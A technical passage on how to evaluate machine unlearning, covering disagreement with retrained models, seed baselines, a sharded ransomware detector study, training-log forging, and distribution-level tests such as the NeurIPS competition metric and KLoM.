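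### Reporting three sets and two comparison models

Separate results for the forget, retain and test sets show where an unlearned model's predictions differ from the retrained model's. Much of this can be worked out from the published accuracies for the highly memorized set. The retrained model labels every retain image correctly, so an unlearned model's error rate on the retain set equals its disagreement rate there. On the forget and test sets, the accuracy gap between the two models gives only a lower bound on their disagreement.

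| Model | Forget set: at least | Retain set: exactly | Test set: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tune | 22.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| L1-sparse | 32.2% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| NegGrad | 61.7% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 25.0% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Influence unlearning | 51.1% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| SalUn | 8.9% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Random-label | 0.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The original model fits the retain set perfectly, but its predictions differ from the retrained model's on three-quarters of the forget set. Influence unlearning leaves much of the forget set memorized and damages performance on the other images. SalUn comes fairly close to the retrained model's accuracy on all three sets.

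Random-label almost matches the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, but its disagreement there could be much higher than 0.7%. Both models get about 77% of those images wrong, and they may give different wrong labels. There is no reason to expect a model trained on random labels to make the natural mistakes a retrained model would make. ToW can't detect this difference, so a report should include the disagreement rate for each set as well as the accuracies.

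In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on five image datasets and did separate the three sets. For each set, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's and measured how far the result was from 1. They used original and retrained models from ten random seeds. Fine-tuning was a reliable baseline when its settings were well chosen, but training only to increase error on the forget set consistently performed poorly. Their scores still compare accuracies, so they don't measure whether the models made the same mistakes.

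Every such table should include the original model, because it shows what a method would score by doing nothing. If the original model matches the retrained model as closely as the unlearned models do, the test provides no evidence that unlearning achieved anything. The forget set may have had little effect on the outputs, or the test may be too weak to detect its effect.

The table should also include a second retrained model, trained with a different seed, as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues give retraining a ToW of exactly 1.000, with no uncertainty, because that is the score of a retrained model compared with itself. Their accuracy intervals suggest that a second retrained model would typically score between 0.92 and 0.97 on the highly memorized set, depending on how they calculated the intervals. SalUn's 0.886 ± 0.082 overlaps that range, so its score below 1 is only weak evidence that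 it differs from retraining.

The seed baseline matters even more for the disagreement rates. If the memorization figures cover all 60,000 images, held-out images account for 3.59 percentage points of the original model's 3.61% disagreement on the least memorized set. Removing 3,000 images that the network would classify correctly anyway probably has little effect on its predictions for held-out images, so two retrained models would probably disagree about as often. NegGrad+ at 4.3% and influence unlearning at 4.0% would then be less than a percentage point above the baseline.

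*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that results varied substantially across training seeds in image classification and two other areas, so a single seed may not characterize a method. In a three-seed comparison in *Unmerge* (2026), NegGrad+ and Random-label swapped ranks, but the difference between them was small enough to be noise.

If every unlearning run is compared with the same retrained model, the spread across runs leaves out the variation between retrained models. This applies to the spread reported in one part of the *Unmerge* experiments, where retraining always began from a fixed checkpoint and used the same data order, so all three seeds shared one retrained model. A second retrained model gives a first estimate of the missing variation, but judging whether the distributions match requires many unlearned and many retrained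 models.

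## A ransomware detector retrained in pieces and checked against full retraining

The CIFAR-10 methods alter a finished network, so users must then check how much influence the forget set still has. Another approach organizes training from the start to make deletion easy. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in *Machine Unlearning*. A 2026 study of ransomware detection used SISA and measured disagreement with a retrained model. Its results show how disagreement can be high even when the deleted data have no influence left.

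### How sharded training works

SISA works in four steps:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, so that each example belongs to only one.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. To classify an input, let every model vote and output the most common label.
4. To delete an example, remove it from its shard and retrain that shard's model from the beginning.

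Slicing can shorten the retraining step. The developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves the model before each addition, so retraining can start from the last version trained without the deleted example.

After retraining, no model in the vote has learned from the deleted example. This is called exact unlearning, because the result has the same distribution as a model trained without the example. Bourtoule and colleagues define this distribution by running the same training method on the remaining data, so the right comparison for a sharded model is another sharded model. The guarantee assumes that people don't choose what to delete after seeing the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a modified scheme for deletion requests that depend on the model.

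The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a fraction of the data. In the 2019 experiments, using 20 shards with slicing made deletion 4.6 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on house numbers, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, deletion was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from pretrained networks reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points.

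### The ransomware experiment

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) ran 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 harmless ones on Windows 11 in an isolated environment. They described each program's behavior with 103 numbers covering activity such as file changes and network traffic.

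The detector is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 point for a correct label and penalties of 0.5 points for a false alarm and 2 points for missing ransomware. In each of five folds, the team trained it on 1,600 programs and tested it on the other 400.

The experiments used 5, 10 or 20 shards and deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples in each of 1, 5 or 10 successive rounds. The deletions came either from one shard or from several. That makes 54 combinations, or 270 configurations over the five folds.

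After the deletions, the team trained an "oracle" on the retain set and measured its disagreement with the sharded detector, separately on the forget and retain sets. They took low disagreement as confirmation that the unlearning had worked.

However, the oracle is a single unsharded network trained on the whole retain set for 5,000 steps, while each retrained shard model was trained for 2,000 steps on its own small part of the data. The paper says the team fixed global random seeds, but not whether the oracle and the shard models used matching ones. It reports no seed baseline.

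### Disagreement caused by sharding

When all deletions came from one shard, retain-set disagreement stayed between about 1.4% and 4.5%. It depended much more on the number of shards than on the amount deleted. The table compares these rates with the accuracy lost to sharding before any deletion. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of ransomware caught. Test error is calculated as 1 − F1, which equals the actual error rate on a balanced test set if false alarms and misses are equally common.

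| Shards | F1 before deletion | Approximate test error | Error above the unsharded detector's | Retain-set disagreement, smallest deletion | Retain-set disagreement, largest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.980 | 2.0% | 1.3 points | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.968 | 3.2% | 2.4 points | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.953 | 4.7% | 4.0 points | 4.4% | 4.2% |

The unsharded detector had an F1 of 0.9925, or an error of about 0.75%. By the lower bound given earlier, the sharded and unsharded detectors already disagreed on at least 1.3% to 4.0% of test programs before any deletion. After the smallest deletion, the disagreement rates on the retain set are only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher. This suggests that sharding caused most of the disagreement, although the comparison is approximate because the errors come from test programs and the disagreement rates from training programs.

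The smallest deletion with 20 shards is an especially clear example. It removed one program per fold, so it changed one vote in twenty, which can alter the final label only when the vote is nearly tied. Yet the sharded detector and the oracle disagreed on about 70 of the 1,599 remaining programs.

Forget-set disagreement in the same configuration was 20%, because the two detectors disagreed about the deleted program in one of the five folds. The standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so the figure provides almost no evidence about unlearning.

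### When the shards run out of data

Disagreement rose much higher when the team spread repeated deletions over several shards. The numbers of deleted programs below are calculated from the published rates.

| Deletion | Programs deleted, of 1,600 | Forget set, 5 shards | Forget set, 10 shards | Forget set, 20 shards | Retain set, 5 shards | Retain set, 10 shards | Retain set, 20 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
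| 1%, once | 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10%, once | 160 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 10%, five times | 800 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 10%, ten times | 1,550 | 7.2% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 8.8% | 43.2% | 53.6% |

The six rates in the last row don't fit the paper's total of about 160 deleted programs. Each rate is an average of whole-number counts over five folds, and together they fit 1,550 programs deleted and 50 kept. For example, 53.6% is 134 disagreements out of 250, with 50 programs in each of the five folds. Each round apparently removed 10% of the original training set, so ten rounds removed nearly all of it.

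With 20 shards, the remaining 50 programs average 2.5 per shard. Ferdous and colleagues excluded any shard with fewer than ten programs from the vote, so probably no shard models were left. They attribute the collapse in performance to shards having too little data and describe the resulting output as "random or biased." But the detector's F1 was zero in every fold, so it caught no ransomware, whereas random labels would have caught about half. These results fit a detector that labels every program benign.

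In a balanced two-class task, random labels disagree with another model's labels half the time. Labeling every program "benign" does about the same, because it disagrees with the oracle on every program the oracle calls ransomware. The 52.5% disagreement is therefore roughly what a detector with no information about the programs would produce. If the detector calls everything benign, neither the deleted programs nor any others influence its predictions, even though its disagreement is the highest in the study.

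The 40.2% disagreement for ten shards is an average of two very different outcomes. The published means and standard deviations are consistent with the detector collapsing in four folds, with disagreement near 49%, and working in the fifth, with disagreement near 5%.

Disagreement rose on the retain set as well as the forget set, which also suggests a general loss of accuracy. If the detector had kept information specifically about the deleted programs, it would probably have disagreed with the oracle more on the forget set than on the retain set. After five rounds of 10% deletions, the two disagreement rates differed by less than half a percentage point for every shard count.

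### A better comparison for a sharded detector

A test of whether shard retraining matches retraining from scratch should use as its reference a second sharded detector trained on the retain set alone, with the same number of shards and training steps. The disagreement between two such reference detectors trained with different seeds would provide the seed baseline.

Even disagreement above that baseline might not come from the deleted data. The original shard models trained for 5,000 steps and the retrained ones for 2,000, so the retrained models could be undertrained.

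Comparison with the unsharded oracle instead measures how much a customer's results would change if the developer gave up sharding. Giving it up might be sensible for this dataset, because the unsharded detector trained in about 34 seconds and was more accurate. The paper compares 5 to 30 seconds for deletion with 80 to 330 seconds for full retraining, but the longer times are for training every shard.

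The study's other check was a membership inference attack, for which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score stayed close to 0.5 after deletion, but it was also 0.500 to 0.502 before deletion, when the detector had been trained on the data. Since the attack couldn't detect training data in the original model, it can't show that unlearning removed them. According to the published algorithm, the attack run after deletion compared retained programs with test programs, so it didn't test the deleted ones.

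### Whether a finished model can prove unlearning

The published algorithm has a flaw that neither check would be likely to reveal. Before dividing the data into shards, it rescales the 103 features using statistics from the whole training set, and it never recalculates those statistics without the deleted programs. Those programs can therefore still slightly affect the inputs to every model, including the oracle. The effect is probably tiny for a small deletion, but it means the unlearning isn't strictly exact.

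In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that unlearning is a property of the procedure and can't be established from the finished model, because different data can produce the same model. Each training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If two examples would move a weight by 1 and 5, the average is 3, the same as for two others that would move it by 2 and 4.

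A dishonest developer could exploit this without changing the model. The developer would replace every batch in the training log that contained the deleted example with one that doesn't contain it but produces almost the same step. The log would then describe a way to reach the same weights without the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they used random search to find substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced individual steps to within about a millionth, in the units of the weights.

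If training with or without an example can produce the same weights, inspecting them can't show whether the example was used. Predictions can't show it either, because they depend only on the weights and the input. Zero disagreement with a retrained model therefore doesn't prove that the developer deleted anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, and that outsiders need a way to check that claim.

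Later work disputes how practical forging is. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that data that can imitate a deleted example's effect become extremely rare as the permitted error shrinks, and argue that an auditor could recognize such data as unusual. They also cite earlier findings that rounding errors make exact forging unrealistic, and that forged steps usually have larger errors than ordinary training noise would produce. These results make a false log easier to detect, but an auditor who sees only the finished model has no log to examine.

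Auditors often have access only to a model's outputs. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, that most machine learning services run on the provider's servers and are opaque to outsiders. Checks of the training process may require logs or internal weights that the provider won't share, but many behavioral tests need only the model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls comparison with a retrained model generally not auditable and proposes replacing it with a criterion that auditors can test on outputs.

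Behavioral evidence can refute a claim of unlearning even if it can't prove one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained models with a random half of a set of candidate batches and then unlearned that half. For each unlearned model, their auditor guessed which batches had been used in training and which had been left out. Guesses that beat chance by enough show that the model retained information about the unlearned batches.

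The audit converts this success into a lower bound on ε, where e^ε is the factor by which the probabilities of unlearning and retraining outcomes may differ. Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small bounds, so the audit did not refute those guarantees. Methods without guarantees, including fine-tuning on the retain set, often had bounds above 50. At ε = 50, the probabilities may differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee.

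This audit requires running the training and unlearning procedures many times, so it is much more demanding than querying one finished model. It also measures something different from disagreement. A detector that always answers "benign" would pass, because its answers reveal nothing about which batches it was trained on.

A developer can also prove to outsiders that it followed the procedure correctly, without revealing the private data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs and adds defenses against two published forging methods. Such a proof could confirm that the developer retrained the right shards, but not that the resulting detector still catches ransomware.

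## Comparing many unlearned models with many retrained models

A researcher who can run both the unlearning and retraining procedures can compare the models they produce, even though no one can tell from a finished model how its developer made it. Retraining equivalence is about the distribution of models each procedure produces across random seeds, so the researcher needs a sample of models from each.

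### The definition

For any set S of possible models, let U(S) be the probability that training on all the data and then unlearning gives a model in S. Let R(S) be the probability that retraining gives one. Unlearning is exact if U(S) = R(S) for every S. It is approximate, with parameters ε and δ, if for every S

U(S) ≤ e^ε × R(S) + δ

R(S) ≤ e^ε × U(S) + δ

The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small probability of outcomes that break the limit. When both are zero, the approximate definition becomes the exact one.

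For example, S could be all the models that label a certain image "cat". Suppose 70% of retrained models are in S. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share of unlearned models in S must then be between about 66% and 74%. If every unlearned model labels the image "cat", δ must be at least 0.3 however large ε is, because 30% of retrained models label the image something else and no unlearned model does.

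*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) states the definition for every possible forget set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker version that fixes the dataset and the forget set. An experiment can only test the weaker version, since a method that passes on one forget set may fail on another.

### Why one pair of models misleads

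Suppose 70% of retrained models and 70% of unlearned models label the image "cat", and the rest label it "dog". The two populations match on this image, but a randomly chosen retrained model and a randomly chosen unlearned one still disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

Now suppose every unlearned model labels the image "cat". A mixed pair disagrees only when the retrained model labels it "dog", which happens 30% of the time. The two populations differ, yet this disagreement rate is below the 42% between two retrained models. A researcher who compared the mixed rate with the seed baseline would conclude that the unlearned models match retraining unusually well.

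The seed baseline misleads here because it covers only the variation among retrained models. The unlearned models have their own variation, which may be larger or smaller. The formula that earlier measured the effect of changing the training data corrects for both. Let p_k now be the share of retrained models that give an input the label k, and q_k the share of unlearned models that do. Subtracting the average of the two within-group disagreement rates from the rate for mixed pairs gives

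(1 − Σ p_k q_k) − ½ [(1 − Σ p_k²) + (1 − Σ q_k²)] = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

This corrected disagreement is zero when the label shares match and positive when they don't. In the first example it is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. In the second it is 0.30 − (0.42 + 0)/2 = 0.09, which equals ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²).

With two labels, the corrected disagreement on one input is the square of the shift in label share, so 0.09 corresponds to a shift of 0.3, or 30 percentage points. For many inputs, the square root of the average corrected disagreement gives a typical shift, with larger shifts counting more.

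A corrected disagreement of zero doesn't prove that the distributions of models match, because it compares predictions on one input at a time. Suppose there are two images, and half of the retrained models and half of the unlearned models label each one "cat". If the retrained models label the images independently, a quarter of them label both "cat". If every unlearned model gives both images the same label, half of the unlearned models label both "cat". Under the definition, the distributions differ, even though the label shares on each image are identical.

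### A test with 20 models of each kind

The identity leads to a practical test. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Train 20 original models on all the data, each with its own seed, and run the unlearning method once on each. Train 20 more models on the retain set alone, with 20 further seeds.
2. Record the label that each of the 40 models gives every input in the forget set, the test set and a sample of the retain set. Analyze the three sets separately.
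3. Calculate the average disagreement rate over the 400 mixed pairs, the 190 pairs of retrained models and the 190 pairs of unlearned models.
4. Subtract the average of the two within-group rates from the mixed rate.
5. Shuffle the 40 models at random into two new groups of 20 and repeat the calculation. Do this 999 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the two populations probably differ.

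Suppose that on the test set, mixed pairs disagree on 6.0% of inputs, retrained pairs on 5.0% and unlearned pairs on 4.0%. The mean of the retrained and unlearned rates is 4.5%, so the corrected disagreement is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting only the seed baseline of 5.0% would have given 1.0 percentage point.

Step 3 leaves out pairs that match a model with itself, so the estimate is right on average, but chance can push it below zero. Suppose 14 of the 20 retrained models and all 20 unlearned ones label an input "cat". Then 120 of the 400 mixed pairs disagree (30%), and 84 of the 190 retrained pairs disagree (44.2%). Subtracting half the retrained rate from the mixed rate gives an estimate of 0.30 − 0.221 = 0.079, compared with the 0.09 that exact shares of 70% and 100% would give.

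The shuffling has to move whole models rather than individual predictions, because one model's predictions all come from the same weights. Even 10,000 predictions from one model are not independent evidence about a training procedure. The 400 mixed pairs aren't independent either, since they involve only 40 models. If the difference is clear, a researcher can put an interval around it by redrawing 20 models from each group with replacement, recalculating the difference, and repeating the process. Each recalculation leaves out any pair that matches a model with its own copy.

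Using more models can compensate for having few test inputs. With one pair of models, reliably detecting a ten-point shift on 500 of every 10,000 test images would take about 1.5 million images, as calculated earlier. Suppose the researcher has only 10,000 images, and all of the 5% seed baseline comes from 1,000 of them on which labels split evenly. If the 500 shifted images are among these 1,000 and errors on different images are independent, about 12 models of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The same chance of detecting a ten-point shift takes about 40 models of each kind for a forget set of 30 images that all shift, and nearly 400 for a single image.

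### How the NeurIPS competition estimated ε

The best-known attempt to apply the definition on this scale was a 1,121-team competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The task used a ResNet-18 that predicted a person's age group from a photograph, and the forget set held about 2% of the training images. Each person's photographs were either all in the forget set or all in the retain set.

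Comparing distributions over millions of weights is impractical, so the organizers compared outputs on each forget image. For every model, they recorded the probability it gave the image's correct label, rescaled so that the values were distributed more like a bell curve. This gave 512 numbers per image from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones.

They then looked for a simple rule to tell the two groups apart. Some rules used a single threshold, for instance classing every value above it as coming from an unlearned model. Others used two thresholds and assigned the values between them to the more concentrated group. Two thresholds can separate groups with similar averages but different spreads, as may happen when every unlearned model gives the same answer.

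Each rule makes two kinds of error. Let a be the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The estimate of ε for the image is the larger of

ln[(1 − δ − a) / b] and ln[(1 − δ − b) / a]

For example, with a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a negligible δ, the two values are ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. The estimate is the larger value, 2.08, so some outcome is about eight times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The organizers kept the highest ε from any rule, because successful unlearning should withstand the strongest test.

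The number of models limits the largest finite ε this method can estimate. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the limit is ln 512, or about 6.2. The organizers set ε to infinity when a rule separated the groups perfectly and discarded rules with only one of the two error rates at zero.

They gave each image points that halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε, then averaged the points to get a forgetting score. They multiplied this score by two ratios: the unlearned models' accuracy divided by the retrained models' accuracy, on the retain set and on the test set. Methods also had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining took.

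In their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues found that several of the top entries scored higher than established methods such as SalUn and NegGrad+. They note that the entrants had developed their methods to maximize this score. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights before retraining on the retain set, and its score fell the most when accuracy was included.

The gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set was a poor substitute for the full test. Several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. Accuracy is an average, so a method can match the retrained models' accuracy while removing too much influence from some images and too little from others.

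Choosing the best rule and measuring its success on the same models overestimates ε, because some rules fit those models by chance. When the team chose the rule on one sample of models and measured its success on another, forgetting scores improved slightly but the ranking of methods didn't change.

The score can also fail to distinguish procedures that treat the forget set differently. *When unlearning is free* (2025) applied it to methods that skipped forget examples with little influence on the model. These methods' scores were within the standard error of the scores for unlearning the full forget set. Either the skipped examples hardly mattered or the score wasn't sensitive enough to detect their effect.

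### KLoM: comparing margins

Georgiev and colleagues proposed a test that needs fewer models. It is called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", and it compares how strongly the two groups of models prefer the correct label. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 models on the retain set. Train 100 more on all the data, and apply the unlearning method to each of those.
2. Choose an input from the forget, retain or validation set, and calculate its margin in all 200 models.
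3. Limit extreme margins to the range from −100 to 100, then sort the margins into 20 bins. This gives one histogram for the retrained models and one for the unlearned models.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the histograms, which is the sum over bins of P × ln(P/Q). Here P is the share of retrained models in the bin and Q is the share of unlearned ones. An empty bin gets a share of 0.00001 if the other histogram has models there, to avoid dividing by zero.
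5. Repeat for every input, and report the 95th percentile for each of the three sets, along with the average of those three figures.

A score of 0 means identical histograms. If the two histograms don't overlap at all, the score is about 12.

Unlike the disagreement rate, KLoM can detect a change in confidence that leaves the label the same. Reporting its 95th percentile also highlights the inputs that unlearning handles worst, which an average over thousands of images can hide.

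KLoM also detects methods that succeed only by damaging the model. An earlier test, U-LiRA, is a membership inference attack that tests whether examples a model has unlearned can be distinguished from examples it never trained on. Georgiev and colleagues showed that aggressively increasing a model's error on the forget set could bring U-LiRA close to its ideal score while lowering validation accuracy by 20%. A model that gives every input the same output also passes U-LiRA. KLoM gives these damaged models bad scores because it compares them directly with retrained ones. It needs on the order of 100 unlearning runs, while U-LiRA generally needs about 2,000.

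KLoM's scores are harder to interpret than a percentage of changed labels, partly because of the rule for empty bins. For example, if 70 of the 100 retrained models fall in one bin and 30 in the next, and all 100 unlearned models fall in the first, the score is 2.84. If one unlearned model moves to the second bin, the score drops to 0.78.

The score also depends on which group varies more. If all the retrained models fall in one bin and the unlearned models split 70 to 30 between that bin and another, the score is only 0.36. KLoM therefore penalizes unlearned models much more for missing behavior that retrained models show than for showing extra behavior. The corrected disagreement rate penalizes both equally.

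With too few models, chance alone produces high scores. A single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds about 0.07 to the score when there are 100 models of each kind, but 0.43 when there are 20. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) reports this problem on CIFAR-10. With 20 or 50 models of each kind, the original and retrained models appeared to differ greatly even on retain and validation images, where their margins should be similar. The distributions became stable only after 80 models.

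Georgiev and colleagues used KLoM to evaluate their own method, which predicts what a retrained model would output and then trains the original model to match. When they trained on real outputs from retrained models instead, the result came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well. But the predictions in their main experiments required training 20,000 models on random halves of the data. They don't count this computation because later deletions can reuse the same models, and 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. Earlier methods often had worse overall KLoM scores than the unchanged original model, which is consistent with the disagreement counts that Zhao and colleagues published for CIFAR-10.

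### Why increasing the error fails

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used KLoM to test gradient ascent methods, which deliberately increase the model's error on the forget set. Some also train on the retain set to repair the damage. They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained related images with a strong shared influence on the model.

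Most runs either left the model close to the original or badly damaged it. For the related images with the strongest influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning. Results were slightly better for random images, where some runs brought the model closer to retraining on the forget set but made it worse elsewhere. On a set of 100 images with less influence, a few runs that combined both steps improved results on the forget set without badly damaging the model, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

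One reason is that gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Unlearning should raise the error on each forget image only to the retrained model's error on that image. Gradient ascent runs without these target values, which differ from image to image.

If the forget set is chosen at random, an unlearned model should be about as accurate on it as on test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that a retrained model's accuracy on n random forget images differs from its test accuracy by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For 500 images and a difference of 10 percentage points, that probability is less than 0.01%. A method that leaves accuracy on such a set far below test accuracy therefore almost certainly doesn't match retraining.

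A further problem is that the retain set usually contains images similar to the forgotten ones. In one example from the paper, four training examples with the same label sit at the same point, and two of them are in the forget set. The retrained model still learns from the other two. Gradient ascent on the forgotten pair exactly cancels the training signal from the retained pair, as if all four had been removed. Of the 12 retained examples, the retrained model classifies 11 correctly and the gradient ascent model classifies 10.

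Some runs on a set of 10 random images appeared to work. The team calls this an illusion, because they could identify the good runs only by comparing them with retrained models. A developer who already had those models wouldn't need to unlearn. When the forget set is small and researchers try enough combinations of settings, one run is likely to score well by luck, so they should choose the settings before they see the final score.

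The dataset can also make unlearning look easy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the team deleted 10% of the training images and compared the original models with retrained ones. The 95th percentile of KLoM was 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on validation images. Since the original models matched retraining about as well on deleted images as on new ones, a method could pass by barely changing the original models. The team recommends checking this gap first.

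### Why the original model must vary too

Many researchers train one original model and start every unlearning run from it, because training takes a lot of compute and unlearning usually takes little. The competition did this for all 512 of its unlearning runs.

An unlearned model retains some of the chance features of the original model it started from, and this can make a sound method look bad. Suppose 70% of original models and 70% of retrained models label an image "cat", and unlearning never changes the label. Unlearned models made from many different originals then have the same distribution of labels on this image as the retrained models. But if every unlearning run starts from the same original, all the unlearned models share its label, and the corrected disagreement is 0.09 if that label is "cat" and 0.49 if it is "dog". The average over possible originals is 0.21 instead of zero,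 and more unlearning runs from the same original don't reduce it.

Triantafillou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated their evaluation with many original models. With only one original model, they had underestimated the forgetting score of one leading entry. That entry added no random noise, so its unlearned models probably stayed closer to their shared starting point.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measured how much each source of randomness matters. The researchers trained 75 original ResNet-18 models for each image dataset, unlearned each one ten times, and recorded accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes. They divided the variance in the results into a part T, from training the original, and a part V, from the unlearning run. With I original models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result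 is

(T + V/J) / I

Increasing J reduces only the second part. In the published variances for UNSIR, a method that damages a model with artificial noise and then repairs it, T was 38.6 and V was 22.9 squared percentage points for accuracy on a deleted class. The standard errors in the table are calculated from those averages.

| Original models | Unlearning runs from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
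| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 75 | 10 | 0.7 points |

Ten original models with one unlearning run each give a much better estimate than one original with a thousand runs.

The problem is worst for methods that involve no randomness. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, and a corrected version of its code gives the same result every time it starts from the same model. Repeating it from one model therefore makes the result look perfectly stable, but across different original models, accuracy on the deleted class had a standard deviation of about 21 points.

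The study also gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget. The best number of unlearning runs per original model is

J = √[(V/T) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning and evaluation)]

rounded up. If the two variances are equal and training costs 25 times as much, this gives five runs. For the methods in the study, the recommended average was between one and five, with the rest of the budget going to more original models.

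The number of originals to train depends on the method. The table shows the average number the study recommends for a 95% interval 2 percentage points wide when deleting a whole class.

| Method | For accuracy on the deleted class | For accuracy on the retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random Labels | 1 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 12 | 1 |
| UNSIR | 184 | 1 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (corrected code) | 1,749 | 358 |

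Random Labels needs only one model because its accuracy on the deleted class hardly varied. The other figures are rough, since they varied widely between classes and the formula becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. They also apply only to average accuracy, so they can't show how many models are needed to compare label shares or margins.

### How many models a test needs

The published tests of whole distributions differ greatly in how many models they use. The figures for the two larger versions are calculated from the settings that Triantafillou and colleagues give: 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models per estimate, and 20 estimates to measure the uncertainty.

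| Test | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS competition | 1 | 512 |
| Later analysis, new models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Later analysis, resampling from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| KLoM | 100 | 100 for each forget set |

Resampling from the pool gave results close to those of the largest version with less than half the training. The variants that needed less training also ranked the methods in the same order as the largest version, except for the one with a single original model. Ranking methods is easier than showing that one matches retraining, which requires enough models to detect a small remaining difference.

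Even the smallest of these tests takes far more compute than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the purpose of unlearning if every deletion needed its own evaluation. The compute is justified if one thorough evaluation can support many later deletions, but that requires evidence that a method performs about as well on new forget sets and datasets. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the leading entries on a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some still outperformed the established methods. The KLoM results on CIFAR-10 also varied greatly between forget sets.

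*Data-Unlearn-Bench* (Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues) provides collections of trained models and the outputs of retrained ones, so other researchers can calculate KLoM without training their own models. A developer with a different model and a new deletion request would still have to train the comparison models.

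## Models that agree with retraining on ordinary inputs and differ elsewhere

Even a comparison of hundreds of unlearned and retrained models covers only the inputs and outputs the researchers record. The tests described so far compare labels, probabilities or margins, usually on examples from the forget, retain and test sets. Two models can match on all of these and still compute their answers from different internal features, or respond differently to slightly altered copies of the same images.

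Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built an unlearning method that resembles retraining in its outputs but leaves the network's internal features exactly as they were, even for the deleted data. It deletes a whole class from an image classifier by changing only the last layer, which turns those features into a score for each label. That layer is trained to reproduce the original model's outputs with the deleted class ruled out, while the rest of the network stays frozen. On CIFAR-10, this took 6.2 seconds, and the resulting model labeled none of the deleted images correctly. Of the six unlearning methods compared, it came closest to retraining on a membership inference attack and second closest in its output probabilities.

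### How different features can give the same outputs

A network describes each image with a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of these features, using different weights for each label. Suppose a label's score is the sum of two features. The features (3, 1) and (5, −1) both give a score of 4, so the features can't be recovered from the score. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into 10 scores, which leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any score.

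Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned model can have the same outputs as a retrained one on all the training data but different features. They start from a retrained model and shift the features of every forget image in a direction that doesn't change the outputs. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that any unlearning method produces one.

### Comparing features with CKA

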